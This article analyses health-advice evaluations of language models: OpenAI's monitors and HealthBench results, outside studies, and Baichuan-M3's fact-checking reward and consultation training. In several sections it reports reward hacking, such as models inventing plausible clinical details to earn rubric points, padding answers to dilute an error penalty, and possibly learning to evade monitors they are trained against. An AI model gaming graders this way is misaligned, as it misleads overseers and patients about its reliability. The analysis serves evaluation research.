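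The comparison with older models is more informative than the one with physicians, because these physicians had to put everything into written replies. In a clinic, a doctor learns the context by asking several short questions.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), also claims that the model asks fewer unnecessary questions. Both claims about questions can be true if the model has become better at deciding when to ask. To show that, OpenAI would have to report how often the model asked when the answer could have changed its advice, and how often it asked when the answer could not have.

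### Monitors on real conversations

OpenAI also runs automatic monitors that flag possible factual problems in real health conversations on ChatGPT. In the two months before the June announcement, the share of health responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71%. Chance is an unlikely explanation because there are billions of health messages a week.

OpenAI does not give the starting rate of flagged responses. If the monitors flagged 10% of responses at first, they now flag 2.9%, and if they started at 1%, they now flag 0.29%. Readers couldn't work out the number of errors even if they knew the starting rate, because OpenAI doesn't report how often flagged responses are wrong or how often the monitors miss a mistake.

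The 71% figure also depends on the monitors working equally well throughout. If they caught half of all faulty responses at the start but only a quarter at the end, a 71% fall in flags would correspond to only a 42% fall in faulty responses. Detection could weaken in this way if OpenAI changed the monitors, or if it trained the model against them or similar checkers, since the model would learn to avoid the mistakes they detect. OpenAI does not say that it did either. On the other hand, if some of the flags are false alarms that occur at a constant rate, the true fall is larger than 71%.

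The most obvious cause is the new model, which replaced GPT-5.3 Instant during those two months. Answer length probably explains little. Shorter answers would be less likely to be flagged, and OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter, but on HealthBench they were about 11% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search the web, which could reduce errors without any improvement in its medical knowledge.

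At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers contained 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant's on "high-stakes" questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%. A language model with web access identified the errors. OpenAI cautions that it chose difficult prompts and that the rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. It does not report medicine separately, so the drop in medical errors could be larger or smaller than 52.5%.

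The launch figure measures false claims, while the monitoring figure measures responses that contain an error. If answers stayed the same length and errors were scattered at random among claims, the share of responses with an error could not fall by a larger percentage than the share of false claims. The fall in real conversations was nevertheless larger, perhaps because the model improved more on ordinary questions than on difficult ones, or because the monitors and the test grader count different things as errors.

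The monitors check for factual problems, so they can pass an answer in which every sentence is true but a vital warning is missing. Language models are also poor at noticing such omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (April 2026) tested whether they could separate medical answers that clinicians had labelled complete from those labelled incomplete, partly using HealthBench data. It reports AUC values of 0.49 to 0.66. AUC here is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is chance. With the models set to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all answers. The physician panel is therefore much more relevant than the monitors for missed red flags.

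Researchers outside OpenAI have built a similar monitor that is easier to inspect. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyses real ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge so that an OpenAI model would not grade OpenAI's answers, and they published the full prompt. Gemini rated the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of any safeguards, then gave an overall safety score. One researcher read samples from each country and traced all 128 conversations labelled high-risk to a concrete failure. This suggests few false alarms, but it depends on one person's reading, and the check could not show how many risky answers Gemini had missed.

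### From physicians' feedback to criteria

By June 2026, physicians working with OpenAI had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. They judge whether a response is accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful, and they point out where it misses context, sounds too confident or should send the user to a doctor. They also describe what an ideal response would do. OpenAI turns this feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria that its researchers use to measure models. For example, a physician might note that a model answered a question about a headache after a fall without asking about blood thinners. OpenAI could then add points for asking about them to a rubric, and researchers could check whether the next model asks.

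OpenAI describes the criteria as a way to measure responses and says that physicians' feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds". It does not say that the rubrics serve as training rewards. Even if they are not used as rewards, researchers who use them to choose between candidate versions of a model will tend to pick one that does well on them.

The network has more than 260 physicians, and its numbers of countries, languages and specialties match those of the physicians who helped to build HealthBench, so the two groups probably overlap heavily. Each physician would have reviewed about 2,700 responses on average. OpenAI does not state whether the panel's judges also came from this network. If they did, the same group defined a good answer, wrote the test and judged the result.

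A standard developed by 260 physicians is likely to be better than one written by engineers, but any preferences the physicians share would affect both the rubric scores and the panel's judgments. If they tend to favour long lists of warning signs, a model that learns to produce such lists will score higher on the rubrics and also please the panel, so the two results would not be independent evidence of improvement. Ratings from physicians who did not help write the criteria could show whether others also see the improvement.

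### Later models

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6 with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, and released GPT-6 Astra in September. These are their length-corrected scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 44.1 | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 |
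| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 54.0 | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 |

The August version of Sol improved on GPT-5.5 Instant by much more than GPT-5.5 Instant had improved on its predecessor, and Sol's answers were shorter on every test except Professional. OpenAI also reports that Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on high-stakes prompts, user-flagged conversations and prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT use. Luna's rates were more than 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

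Sol did significantly worse than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. GPT-6 Astra later improved on Sol in these simulations.

Thirteen months after GPT-5's release, GPT-6 Astra finally passed it on Hard, scoring 36.6 to GPT-5's 34.7 under the same length correction. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the original tests. It now considers HealthBench close to a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, where remaining differences may mostly be noise. It recommends Professional for measuring further progress because it found that gains on that benchmark predicted gains on its internal held-out tests much better. That is a sensible reason to switch, but outsiders can't check the finding without those tests, and Professional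 is also the benchmark on which OpenAI's recent models have gained most.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52 points on the *Healthcare & Medical Index* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 58. The index includes clinical knowledge and agentic work, so it measures how capable a model is at medical tasks more than how often it gives patients dangerous advice.

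### What outside experts found

Two headlines from 2026 that seem to contradict OpenAI's account are about much older models. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reported that chatbots answer health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. The original paper, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), describes a university competition the researchers held in fall 2024, in which 34 participants collected 212 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama3-8b. About two thirds of the answers came from Gemini.

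Nine physicians divided the answers among themselves, so only one rated each answer. An answer counted as accurate if it scored at least 3 for validity on a scale from 0 to 5. By that standard, 76.2% of all answers were accurate, as were 84.6% of GPT-4o's. The physicians gave 67.3% of answers a harm rating of 2 or lower. The competition offered $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, which gave participants a reason to look for bad answers. Mingole and colleagues' figures are useful for understanding the models of 2024, but they do not apply to GPT-5.5 Instant.

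The other headline comes from BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026), a press release about an audit in BMJ Open. The researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok in February 2025, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. That was before OpenAI published HealthBench or released GPT-5. The researchers also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the result is closer to a stress test than to an everyday error rate.

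Studies of the newer generation are more favourable. In a blinded comparison published in November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, evaluators rated 150 answers to respiratory questions from each of three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Clinically acceptable | Major factual error | Major safety error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
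| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 7.3% | 10.0% |

These are absolute rates, which OpenAI's monitoring figure doesn't include. ChatGPT made five major safety errors in 150 answers, a rate of 3.3% (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 7.6%). The questions cover only one area of medicine, but a true rate anywhere in that range would mean many unsafe answers at ChatGPT's scale.

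*Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, from July 2026, tested GPT-5.5 Instant. Five experts rated its answers to 15 questions from patients with high-risk human papillomavirus, with each question asked three times. They scored it 0.25 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 for accuracy and 0.27 points higher for safety, a modest lead over a much older model from 2024.

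In the November study *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, reviewers found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 chatbot answers about a wrist injury. None of the 8 came from ChatGPT 5.5, and no answer contained potentially harmful advice. But ChatGPT gave only 11 of the answers, and zero errors in 11 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 28%.

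These three studies compare ChatGPT with rival products, so they cannot show whether GPT-5.5 Instant makes fewer mistakes than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI kept GPT-5.3 Instant available to paying users for three months after the May launch and replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, so outside researchers had about that long to test the two versions side by side in ChatGPT.

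## Baichuan-M3: hallucinations halved, according to the fact-checker used in training

OpenAI has disclosed too little about its training for outsiders to link its reliability gains to rubrics, but Baichuan publishes its reward formulas and its models' weights. It also compares its third model, Baichuan-M3, with a version trained without a separate penalty for unsupported claims. The comparison suggests that rubric rewards alone made the model hallucinate more, and that adding the penalty then halved the rate. Both findings depend on Baichuan's own fact-checker.

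Baichuan released an earlier model, Baichuan-M2, in August 2025. It has 32 billion parameters and scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, second only to GPT-5 at the time. But rubric training also made it tend to "cover everything", as the paper *Baichuan-M2* puts it, so its answers were often long and repetitive.

Baichuan first tried a bonus for shorter responses. A response of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) earned an extra $4/\sqrt{L}$, or 0.2 for 400 tokens and 0.1 for 1,600. The bonus applied only when about four fifths of the sampled responses to a prompt had passed a quality threshold, and the lowest-scoring fifth never received it. Responses became shorter while HealthBench scores kept rising.

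The bonus did not address the content of the answers. In February 2026, *Baichuan-M3* described a more serious problem with the older model. Once M2 met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which increased the risk of hallucination. For example, if a criterion rewards mentioning a relevant drug interaction, a model that has not learned one can earn points by naming something plausible, because a grader that checks only the criterion may well accept it. Smaller controlled experiments have found similar side effects.

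### Checking claims during training

For M3, which has 235 billion parameters, Baichuan kept the rubric grader and ran a fact verifier alongside it. A small language model first splits each sampled response into claims. Each claim must state a single fact and make sense on its own, so the model replaces pronouns with what they refer to. It also drops repetitions and fragments that state no fact.

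A search agent then looks up each claim in medical sources such as clinical guidelines. It searches until it judges the evidence sufficient, then labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

One training step can produce thousands of claims, and searching for every one would be too slow and expensive. The system therefore stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims that are identical or close enough in meaning. As the store grew, the share of claims it covered rose from under 40% to around 80%, and outside searches fell by about 85%.

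Baichuan acknowledges that this shortcut can confuse claims that differ only slightly in dosage. This matters because Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench's rubrics often miss wrong doses too, a gap that a fact verifier should fill. Baichuan relies on a later "denoising" step to correct such mistakes, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it's hard to see how it would separate two doses that the store had already confused.

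### Two ways to game a plain penalty

The simplest way to use the verdicts is to subtract the share of bad claims from the rubric reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric reward on its usual scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Baichuan found two ways a model can exploit this formula.

A model can lower its error rate by padding its responses. If a response has 20 claims and 2 are false, its error rate is 10%. Adding 20 easy true claims lowers the rate to 5%, although both errors remain. A model can also give short, vague answers, which contain few claims that could be wrong but leave out useful advice.

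Against padding, M3's training groups claims with similar meanings and counts each group once. It also gives every remaining claim a "salience" weight $w_k$, so the penalty becomes

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k\,b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $b_k$ is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. According to Baichuan, the weights make errors in core diagnostic statements more costly than errors in marginal remarks.

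The definition of salience gives little reason to expect that. A claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the response, including the one it came from. A padding sentence such as "Regular sleep is good for your health" produces a claim almost identical to itself, with a weight close to 1. A drug dose within a long sentence about treatment could easily get a lower weight. Grouping should stop a model from repeating one true statement in different words, but the model could still dilute the penalty with a variety of easy true statements.

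### When the penalty applies

To discourage the model from saying less, Baichuan phases in the penalty as the rubric reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95. The combined reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50\,(R_{\text{task}}-0.85)}}$$

A response with a low rubric reward faces almost no fact penalty, so the model can first learn to give a complete answer. The table works out the total reward for responses in which 5% or 20% of the claims, by weight, are refuted or uncertain:

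| Rubric reward | Share of penalty applied | Total reward, 5% bad claims | Total reward, 20% bad claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.900 | 0.751 |

When 5% of a response's claims are bad, meeting more criteria always raises its total reward. When 20% are bad, the total reward falls from 0.785 to 0.715 as the rubric reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so a response with many doubtful claims can earn more by meeting fewer criteria. This can happen once more than 8% of the claims are bad, which is about the average for M3 without the penalty. The model can also avoid the loss by correcting its claims, as Baichuan intended, and M3's final HealthBench score does not suggest that it learned to meet fewer criteria on a large scale.

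### Rubrics that change during training

Baichuan also changed the rubrics. It blames part of M2's behavior on rubrics that were written from the question alone, stayed the same throughout training and became predictable. M2 learned to exploit them by padding its answers, adding defensive stock phrases and inventing details.

M3 keeps a core set of criteria of this kind and adds a second set that depends on the model's recent answers. A language model searches high-scoring answers for hidden defects and drafts criteria to penalize those defects. Human experts approve or reject each draft. An approved criterion is added to the rubric only if many current answers violate it, and is removed once almost none do. For example, if the model began to end every answer with the same list of warnings, a new criterion could deduct points for irrelevant warnings until it stopped doing so.

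Changing the criteria is a sensible response to gaming, though a habit could return after the criterion penalizing it is removed. Baichuan reports no comparison of training with and without the changing criteria, so their effect on hallucinations is unknown.

### The ablation

Baichuan did test the fact penalty separately. It ran the following models on HealthBench and passed their answers through a version of its fact verifier, an evaluation that it calls HealthBench-Hallu. The last column is Baichuan's weighted hallucination rate, which counts a refuted claim as one error and an uncertain claim as half an error:

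| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| M3 without the fact penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

With the penalty, the share of refuted claims fell by 48% and the share of uncertain claims by 43%, while the HealthBench score fell by 1.1 points. This is good evidence that the penalty lowered the measured hallucination rate.

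The comparison between M2 and M3 is less informative about the penalty's effect, because M3 is also seven times as large and was trained differently. The weighted rate fell by almost 5 points from M2 to M3. Even without the penalty, M3's rate was 2 points lower than M2's, so about two fifths of the fall came from other changes.

Baichuan also tracked three training runs from the same intermediate version of the model. The run with rubric rewards alone reached the highest HealthBench score, about 0.68, but its hallucination rate rose to about 8%. A plain penalty lowered the hallucination rate but also sharply lowered the HealthBench score. The phased-in penalty cut the rate to about 3.5% and kept the score at about 0.665.

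The rubric-only run matters most for judging rubric-based training. Hallucinations increased in that run while the rubric score improved, as Baichuan had suspected from M2. The main weakness is that Baichuan does not report repeating any of the runs, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance.

### Whether M3 beats GPT-5.2

Baichuan's headline figure for M3 comes from the weighted formula:

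$$2.45\% + 0.5 \times 2.07\% \approx 3.5\%$$

For GPT-5.2-High, the same calculation gives 3.8%. Baichuan presents M3's rate as the lowest of the models it compared, but when only refuted claims are counted, GPT-5.2-High has a lower rate than M3 (2.37% versus 2.45%).

M3 scores better than GPT-5.2 if an uncertain claim counts as more than about 0.11 of an error. Most people would probably choose a higher weight, so Baichuan's choice of one half is defensible. But an uncertain claim may be true and just hard to find in the sources the agent searches. M3's training penalised uncertain claims as heavily as refuted ones, which taught the model to avoid statements that this kind of search could not confirm. GPT-5.2 presumably had no such training. Baichuan also gives no confidence intervals and does not state how many answers it checked. For these reasons, the two models are best regarded as tied.

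A rate per claim also doesn't show how many errors a reader meets in each answer. When Baichuan tested its claim extractor, the small model found an average of about 47 claims per answer. If M3's answers contain about that many, a refuted rate of 2.45% means slightly more than one refuted claim per answer, compared with about two for the version without the penalty. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but many answers would still contain an error.

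The weighted rate also lacks the protections against padding that Baichuan added to the training reward. It divides by the raw number of claims, without grouping them or weighting them by salience, so a model could lower its rate by adding distinct true statements. Baichuan could rule this out by publishing the number of claims per answer for each model.

### How independent the test is

HealthBench-Hallu uses the fact verifier from training in a slower and more precise configuration. GPT-5 replaces the small model for extracting claims, and the search agent looks up every claim instead of reusing stored verdicts.

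Both changes make the result more convincing. The small extractor, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on GPT-5's examples but found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, and 46% of the claims it listed were absent from GPT-5's list. An ordinary model of the same size found only 30%. The evaluation therefore included many claims of a kind that training would have missed, and M3's hallucination rate still fell by half. The improvement is unlikely to come merely from exploiting the small extractor's gaps or from the confusion between similar doses.

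The same kind of search agent still checks facts in both training and the test. If the agent tends to accept a common but outdated recommendation, training would reward M3 for repeating it, and the evaluation would count it as correct. Baichuan measured how closely its extractor matched GPT-5 but reports no comparison of the agent's verdicts with physicians' verdicts.

Agnoli and colleagues had to correct their fact verifier's estimate by almost 10 points, while the effect of Baichuan's penalty is 3 points. Errors that affect both versions of M3 equally would mostly leave the comparison intact, so whether M3 learned to exploit the fact-checker's errors matters more than how large they are. Physicians could test for this by judging a sample of claims from both versions without knowing which version made each one.

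### Did M3 learn more medicine?

Baichuan also examined why the rate fell, using what it calls knowledge probes. These compare a claim in an answer with the model's apparent internal knowledge and classify the two as consistent, partly mismatched or contradictory. A refuted claim that is consistent with the internal knowledge is an "honest error", because that knowledge is also wrong. If the two conflict, the claim is false even though the model's internal knowledge was at least partly correct.

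Among supported claims, 88.3% were consistent with the model's internal knowledge. Among refuted claims, the consistent share rose to 44.9% with the fact penalty. Baichuan concludes that the penalty mainly trained M3 to stay within its existing knowledge and did not add to it.

The increase supports that explanation, but Baichuan goes too far in calling the remaining errors predominantly honest, since only 44.9% of them are. In the other 55%, about 1.3% of all M3's claims, the output still conflicts at least partly with what the probe found inside the model. Baichuan also does not explain how its probe determines what the model represents as true, and a different method could give different shares.

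If the explanation is right, M3 resembles GPT-5, which gave fewer wrong answers than o3 on SimpleQA but hardly any more correct ones. A model that leaves out what it doesn't know is safer but still can't supply the missing facts.

### Outside tests of M2 and M3

Baichuan has released the weights of both models, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. But no outside group appears to have published a claim-by-claim hallucination rate for either one, and the available tests measure other things.

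The largest is by Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, who ran 61 models on a collection of 30 medical benchmarks. They split the benchmarks into tasks with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations, and open-ended tasks that language models judge. These are the "win rates" they calculated across each group, with a general-purpose model for comparison in each case:

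| Model | Checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.559 | 0.413 |

Warner and colleagues say that Baichuan built M3 from Qwen3-235B Thinking. Baichuan's training therefore seems to have improved the open-ended answers without raising scores on questions with a definite answer. This fits the conclusion from the knowledge probes that M3 gained little new knowledge. M2 shows the same pattern when compared with a general-purpose model of similar size, although that model is newer than the one Baichuan used to build M2.

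The gain on open-ended tasks is harder to interpret. These tasks include HealthBench, and language models judged all of them, so M3 may have become better at advising patients, at satisfying this kind of judge, or both. The collection also includes two hallucination tests, Med-HALT and MedHallu, but the overall win rates combine their results with those of the other tests.

M3 did much worse on cases that outside researchers had collected. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,756 real cases in English and Chinese from online medical communities where verified physicians had replied. A language model turned the physicians' advice into about six criteria per case, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers, as it does on HealthBench.

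M3 scored 25.6% on this test, while GPT-5.2 came first of 38 models with 39.2%. Baichuan had reported M3 1.8 points ahead of GPT-5.2-High on HealthBench, but that small lead didn't carry over to this test, which is also rubric-based and uses the same grader. M3 also failed more of the criteria for accuracy (44.0%, against 37.5% for GPT-5.2) and for safety (48.4% against 38.2%). These percentages are not hallucination rates, since an answer can fail a criterion by leaving something out.

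The size of the gap is uncertain. Yan and colleagues list the tested model as "baichuan_m3_plus", so it may not be the version with public weights. Each rubric also comes from the physicians' advice in a single online discussion, which may leave out other good advice. Two physicians reviewed 50 of the cases and approved at least 91% of the criteria. The grader's agreement with them was 0.76 by macro-F1, compared with 0.89 between the two physicians.

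The study also used GPT-4.1 to classify the causes of failure in the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models, including M3. Hallucinations accounted for no more than about 8% of the failures, while neglected details about the patient, such as other illnesses or reasons to avoid a drug, accounted for 35% to 48%. GPT-4.1 might have missed some invented facts, but the result suggests that a model could halve its hallucinations and still fail most of the same cases.

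### Baichuan-M4

Baichuan's next model came out in June 2026 with a reported hallucination rate of 3.3%, compared with 3.5% for M3. Its report, *Baichuan-M4* (Baichuan AI and THUBPM Group, 2026), does not specify how the company measured the rate or whether it used HealthBench-Hallu again. The two figures may not be comparable, and even if they are, the difference is small.

Baichuan tested M3 for hallucinations without tools, whereas M4 can search medical literature and guidelines, including more than 40 million biomedical records. It isn't clear whether M4 could search during its own hallucination test. If it could, a fall of 0.2 points would be a small improvement. In tests by Yan and colleagues, access to outside medical knowledge raised M3's score on cases from January 2026 only from 24.5% to 25.2%.

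Baichuan also reports that M4 leads GPT-5.5 by 15.9 points on HealthBench Hard, without mentioning any correction for answer length. It reports no ablation this time, so it is unclear how much of M4's results come from rubrics, fact-checking or search. The company warns that M4 may still give wrong advice on doses and drug interactions, and that the sources it cites may not fully support its conclusions.

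## Baichuan-M3: asking patients for missing information

Medical advice can be free of false claims and still harm a patient, for instance one who takes blood thinners and hasn't mentioned it. So besides penalising unsupported claims, Baichuan trained M3 to question patients before advising them. On the company's own benchmark, M3 took more complete histories than GPT-5.2 and far more complete ones than experienced physicians. The benchmark measures thoroughness better than judgement, and no outside group appears to have tested M3's questioning.

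### Why good questions are hard to reward

A rubric that scores a single reply mostly rewards the information in that reply. Suppose a woman asks what she can take for a migraine, and the answer depends on whether she is pregnant. The model can ask her, or it can cover both possibilities in a long reply, which would meet many criteria about drugs and doses. Asking may meet only one criterion, because its main benefit comes in the next reply, which is not graded.

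Developers can instead reward a whole conversation, for example by how many relevant facts the model obtained. But then an extra question can hardly lower the score, so the model asks more questions. According to *Baichuan-M3*, this happened when Baichuan trained an early version of M3 with ordinary GRPO and a single reward for the outcome of the consultation. The rubric score rose steadily, but so did the number of redundant questions.

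Baichuan then added a repetition penalty to the reward for the whole conversation. The model repeated itself less, but its questions no longer followed logically from one another. Because the whole conversation gets a single score, a penalty for one repeated question in twenty also lowers the reward for the nineteen good ones.

### A patient who waits to be asked

M3 trained with a simulated patient, a language model that follows a patient profile and a set of rules for its behavior. M2's simulator included patients who took the initiative, but these patients disrupted the consultations and made the simulations hard to reproduce. M3's simulated patient is passive and responds to the model's questions.

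Three quarters of the practice consultations begin with no earlier dialogue, so M3 has to draw out the whole history. The rest begin partway through, with a prepared excerpt in which the patient interrupts with a question, often an anxious one about how serious the problem is. M3 must answer and then return to its own questions. Baichuan hides the excerpt from the simulated patient, which might otherwise copy the excerpt's style and stop being passive.

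Passive simulated patients make training more stable, but they also encourage the model to ask long lists of questions, because the safest strategy with a patient who volunteers little is to ask about everything. Real patients often volunteer the decisive fact, or give a vague answer that needs a follow-up.

### Four stages, each with its own reward

In each practice case, M3 questions the patient, then lists the conditions that could explain the findings, chooses tests and makes a final diagnosis. Each of the four stages has its own reward. A verifier also scores M3's work at each stage, and only work above a threshold moves on to the next stage.

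This filter stops M3 from learning to diagnose from worthless histories. It also gives M3 less practice with incomplete histories, which are common in real consultations. Baichuan trained these skills in a specialist model and later merged it with two others, one for health advice and one for general abilities.

### Penalising a single question

To penalise individual turns, Baichuan developed a method called SPAR (Step-Penalized Advantage with Relative baseline). A grader first scores the whole conversation against a clinical rubric, which gives a global reward $R_{\text{global}}$. A second verifier then checks each turn, meaning one exchange between patient and model, and gives it a factor $\gamma_j$. The factor is 1 for a faultless turn, about 0.9 for a minor fault such as stiff phrasing and about 0.1 for a serious one such as repetition. If a turn has several faults, only the worst counts.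 The advantage of turn $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j\,R_{\text{global}} - \mu_{\text{raw}}}{\sigma_{\text{raw}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{raw}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{raw}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the global rewards of all sampled conversations about the same case, before any penalties.

Suppose M3 holds four conversations with the same patient and earns global rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.112. Turns in the best conversation then get these advantages:

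| Turn | Factor | Penalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless question | 1 | 0.80 | +1.34 |
| Stiffly worded question | 0.9 | 0.72 | +0.63 |
| Repeated question | 0.1 | 0.08 | −5.10 |

Training strongly discourages the repeated question and still encourages the rest of a good conversation.

Comparing penalised rewards with unpenalised ones matters most when a fault is common. If all four conversations contain the same repeated question, the penalised rewards for that turn are 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05. If these were compared with their own mean and standard deviation, the repeat in the best conversation would get +1.34, and training would encourage it. SPAR compares them with the unpenalised rewards instead, so all four repeats get less than −5.

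Minor faults begin to matter later in training, when M3's conversations are similar in quality. If their rewards are 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, for example, the standard deviation falls to 0.011, and a stiffly worded question in the best conversation gets about −6 instead of +0.63. Training therefore corrects M3's worst habits first and its style afterwards, without Baichuan having to schedule that order.

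In Baichuan's comparison, SPAR greatly reduced repetition and kept the questions in a logical order, with GPT-5 grading each quality on a three-point scale. This is reasonable evidence that penalising single turns works better than penalising whole conversations. But none of the faults Baichuan names clearly covers asking a new question whose answer could not change the advice. SPAR may therefore reduce repetition without teaching M3 when to stop asking questions.

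### ScanBench

Baichuan built its own benchmark, ScanBench, to test these skills. It has 303 cases from 12 hospital departments, more than a third of them from general practice. The model questions a simulated patient, orders tests from 38 categories and makes a diagnosis. To score the questioning, Baichuan compiled 8,857 checklist items, about 29 per case, and labelled roughly half of them critical. GPT-4.1 judges which items the conversation covered. Baichuan left out some items that would have been too easy to meet, such as restating the patient's age.

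The human baseline comes from attending physicians at top-grade hospitals, each with at least five years of experience. These are the scores for questioning:

| Measure | M3 | Best other model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning overall | 74.9 | 62.5 (GPT-5.2-High) | under 55 |
| Recognising risk | 75.8 | 48.3 (Qwen3-235B) | 40.1 |
| Clarifying symptoms | 84.5 | 81.4 (GPT-5.2-High) | 74.6 |
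| Pursuing related clues | 72.6 | 54.5 (GPT-5.2-High) | 47.8 |
| Following a standard structure | 59.9 | 43.2 (GPT-5.2-High) | 37.2 |

M3 also came first in choosing tests (72.1) and in diagnosis (74.4).

M3 had a clear advantage over the other models because its training reward and the test have much the same format. M3 was trained to complete a clinical rubric in conversation with a simulated patient, and ScanBench gives points for completing a checklist in the same setting. GPT-5.2 may be just as able to ask the checklist questions but ask fewer of them by default. Baichuan could have tested this by telling GPT-5.2 to take an exhaustive history, but it reports no such run.

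Outsiders could run this check if they had the cases. Baichuan AI planned to release them, but as of May 2026 its model card, *Baichuan-M3-235B*, still said the benchmark would be available "soon".

### Thoroughness or judgement

A 29-item checklist gives no credit for knowing which questions to skip, so the physicians' score of 40.1 for recognising risk does not mean that they miss 60% of dangers. Doctors choose each question based on the previous answers. If a patient's headache began with a cold and comes with no worrying signs, a doctor may skip a dozen questions that would be essential for another headache. The same caution applies to the physicians' low scores in ClinConsensus.

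The scores fit this explanation. The physicians came within 10 points of M3 on clarifying symptoms but trailed by 36 points on recognising risk, where many of the questions are probably routine screening. The scores would also fit if the physicians had overlooked dangers. Reviewers could tell which explanation is right by checking whether the answers to the skipped questions would have changed the diagnosis or treatment.

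M3 also scored higher than the physicians in diagnosis, so some of the questions they skipped may have mattered. But Baichuan doesn't state how many physicians took part, how much time they had or how hard they tried with a patient they knew was simulated. The diagnosis score also rewards an exact match with a disease code, so a doctor who names a broader condition may lose points for a reasonable answer.

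The questioning score does not account for the time and effort that extra questions take. M3's score for pursuing clues keeps rising as a conversation gets longer, while those of general models such as DeepSeek and Qwen fall behind. A long interview may be worthwhile for a patient with a complicated chronic illness, but someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance after two or three questions. Baichuan could make the comparison fairer by reporting how many critical items each model and physician covered per question.

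### What changed on HealthBench

HealthBench is a better check than ScanBench because OpenAI and its physicians wrote it, not Baichuan. M3 scored 0.637 on the context-seeking theme, up from 0.558 for M2, the largest gain of the seven themes. Its score on context awareness, one of the five axes, rose from 0.480 to 0.562. Baichuan credits both gains to the consultation training, which is plausible, but M3 is also much larger than M2, and Baichuan reports no results for a version of M3 without that training.

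The score for emergency referrals barely rose, from 0.746 to 0.754, but on ScanBench M3 beat every other model, including M2, by more than 27 points on recognising risk. ScanBench measures whether a model screens for danger, while the referral score measures how well it responds to a possible emergency in a single reply. Despite this difference, the results suggest that M3's far more thorough screening has done little to improve its advice in emergencies, at least when the user has already described the problem.

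Physicians disagree about context seeking more than about any other theme, which is a further weakness of this score. The eight-point gain is too large for random grading errors to explain, but part of it could come from a grader that gives more credit for questions than many doctors would.

### An outside test of M2

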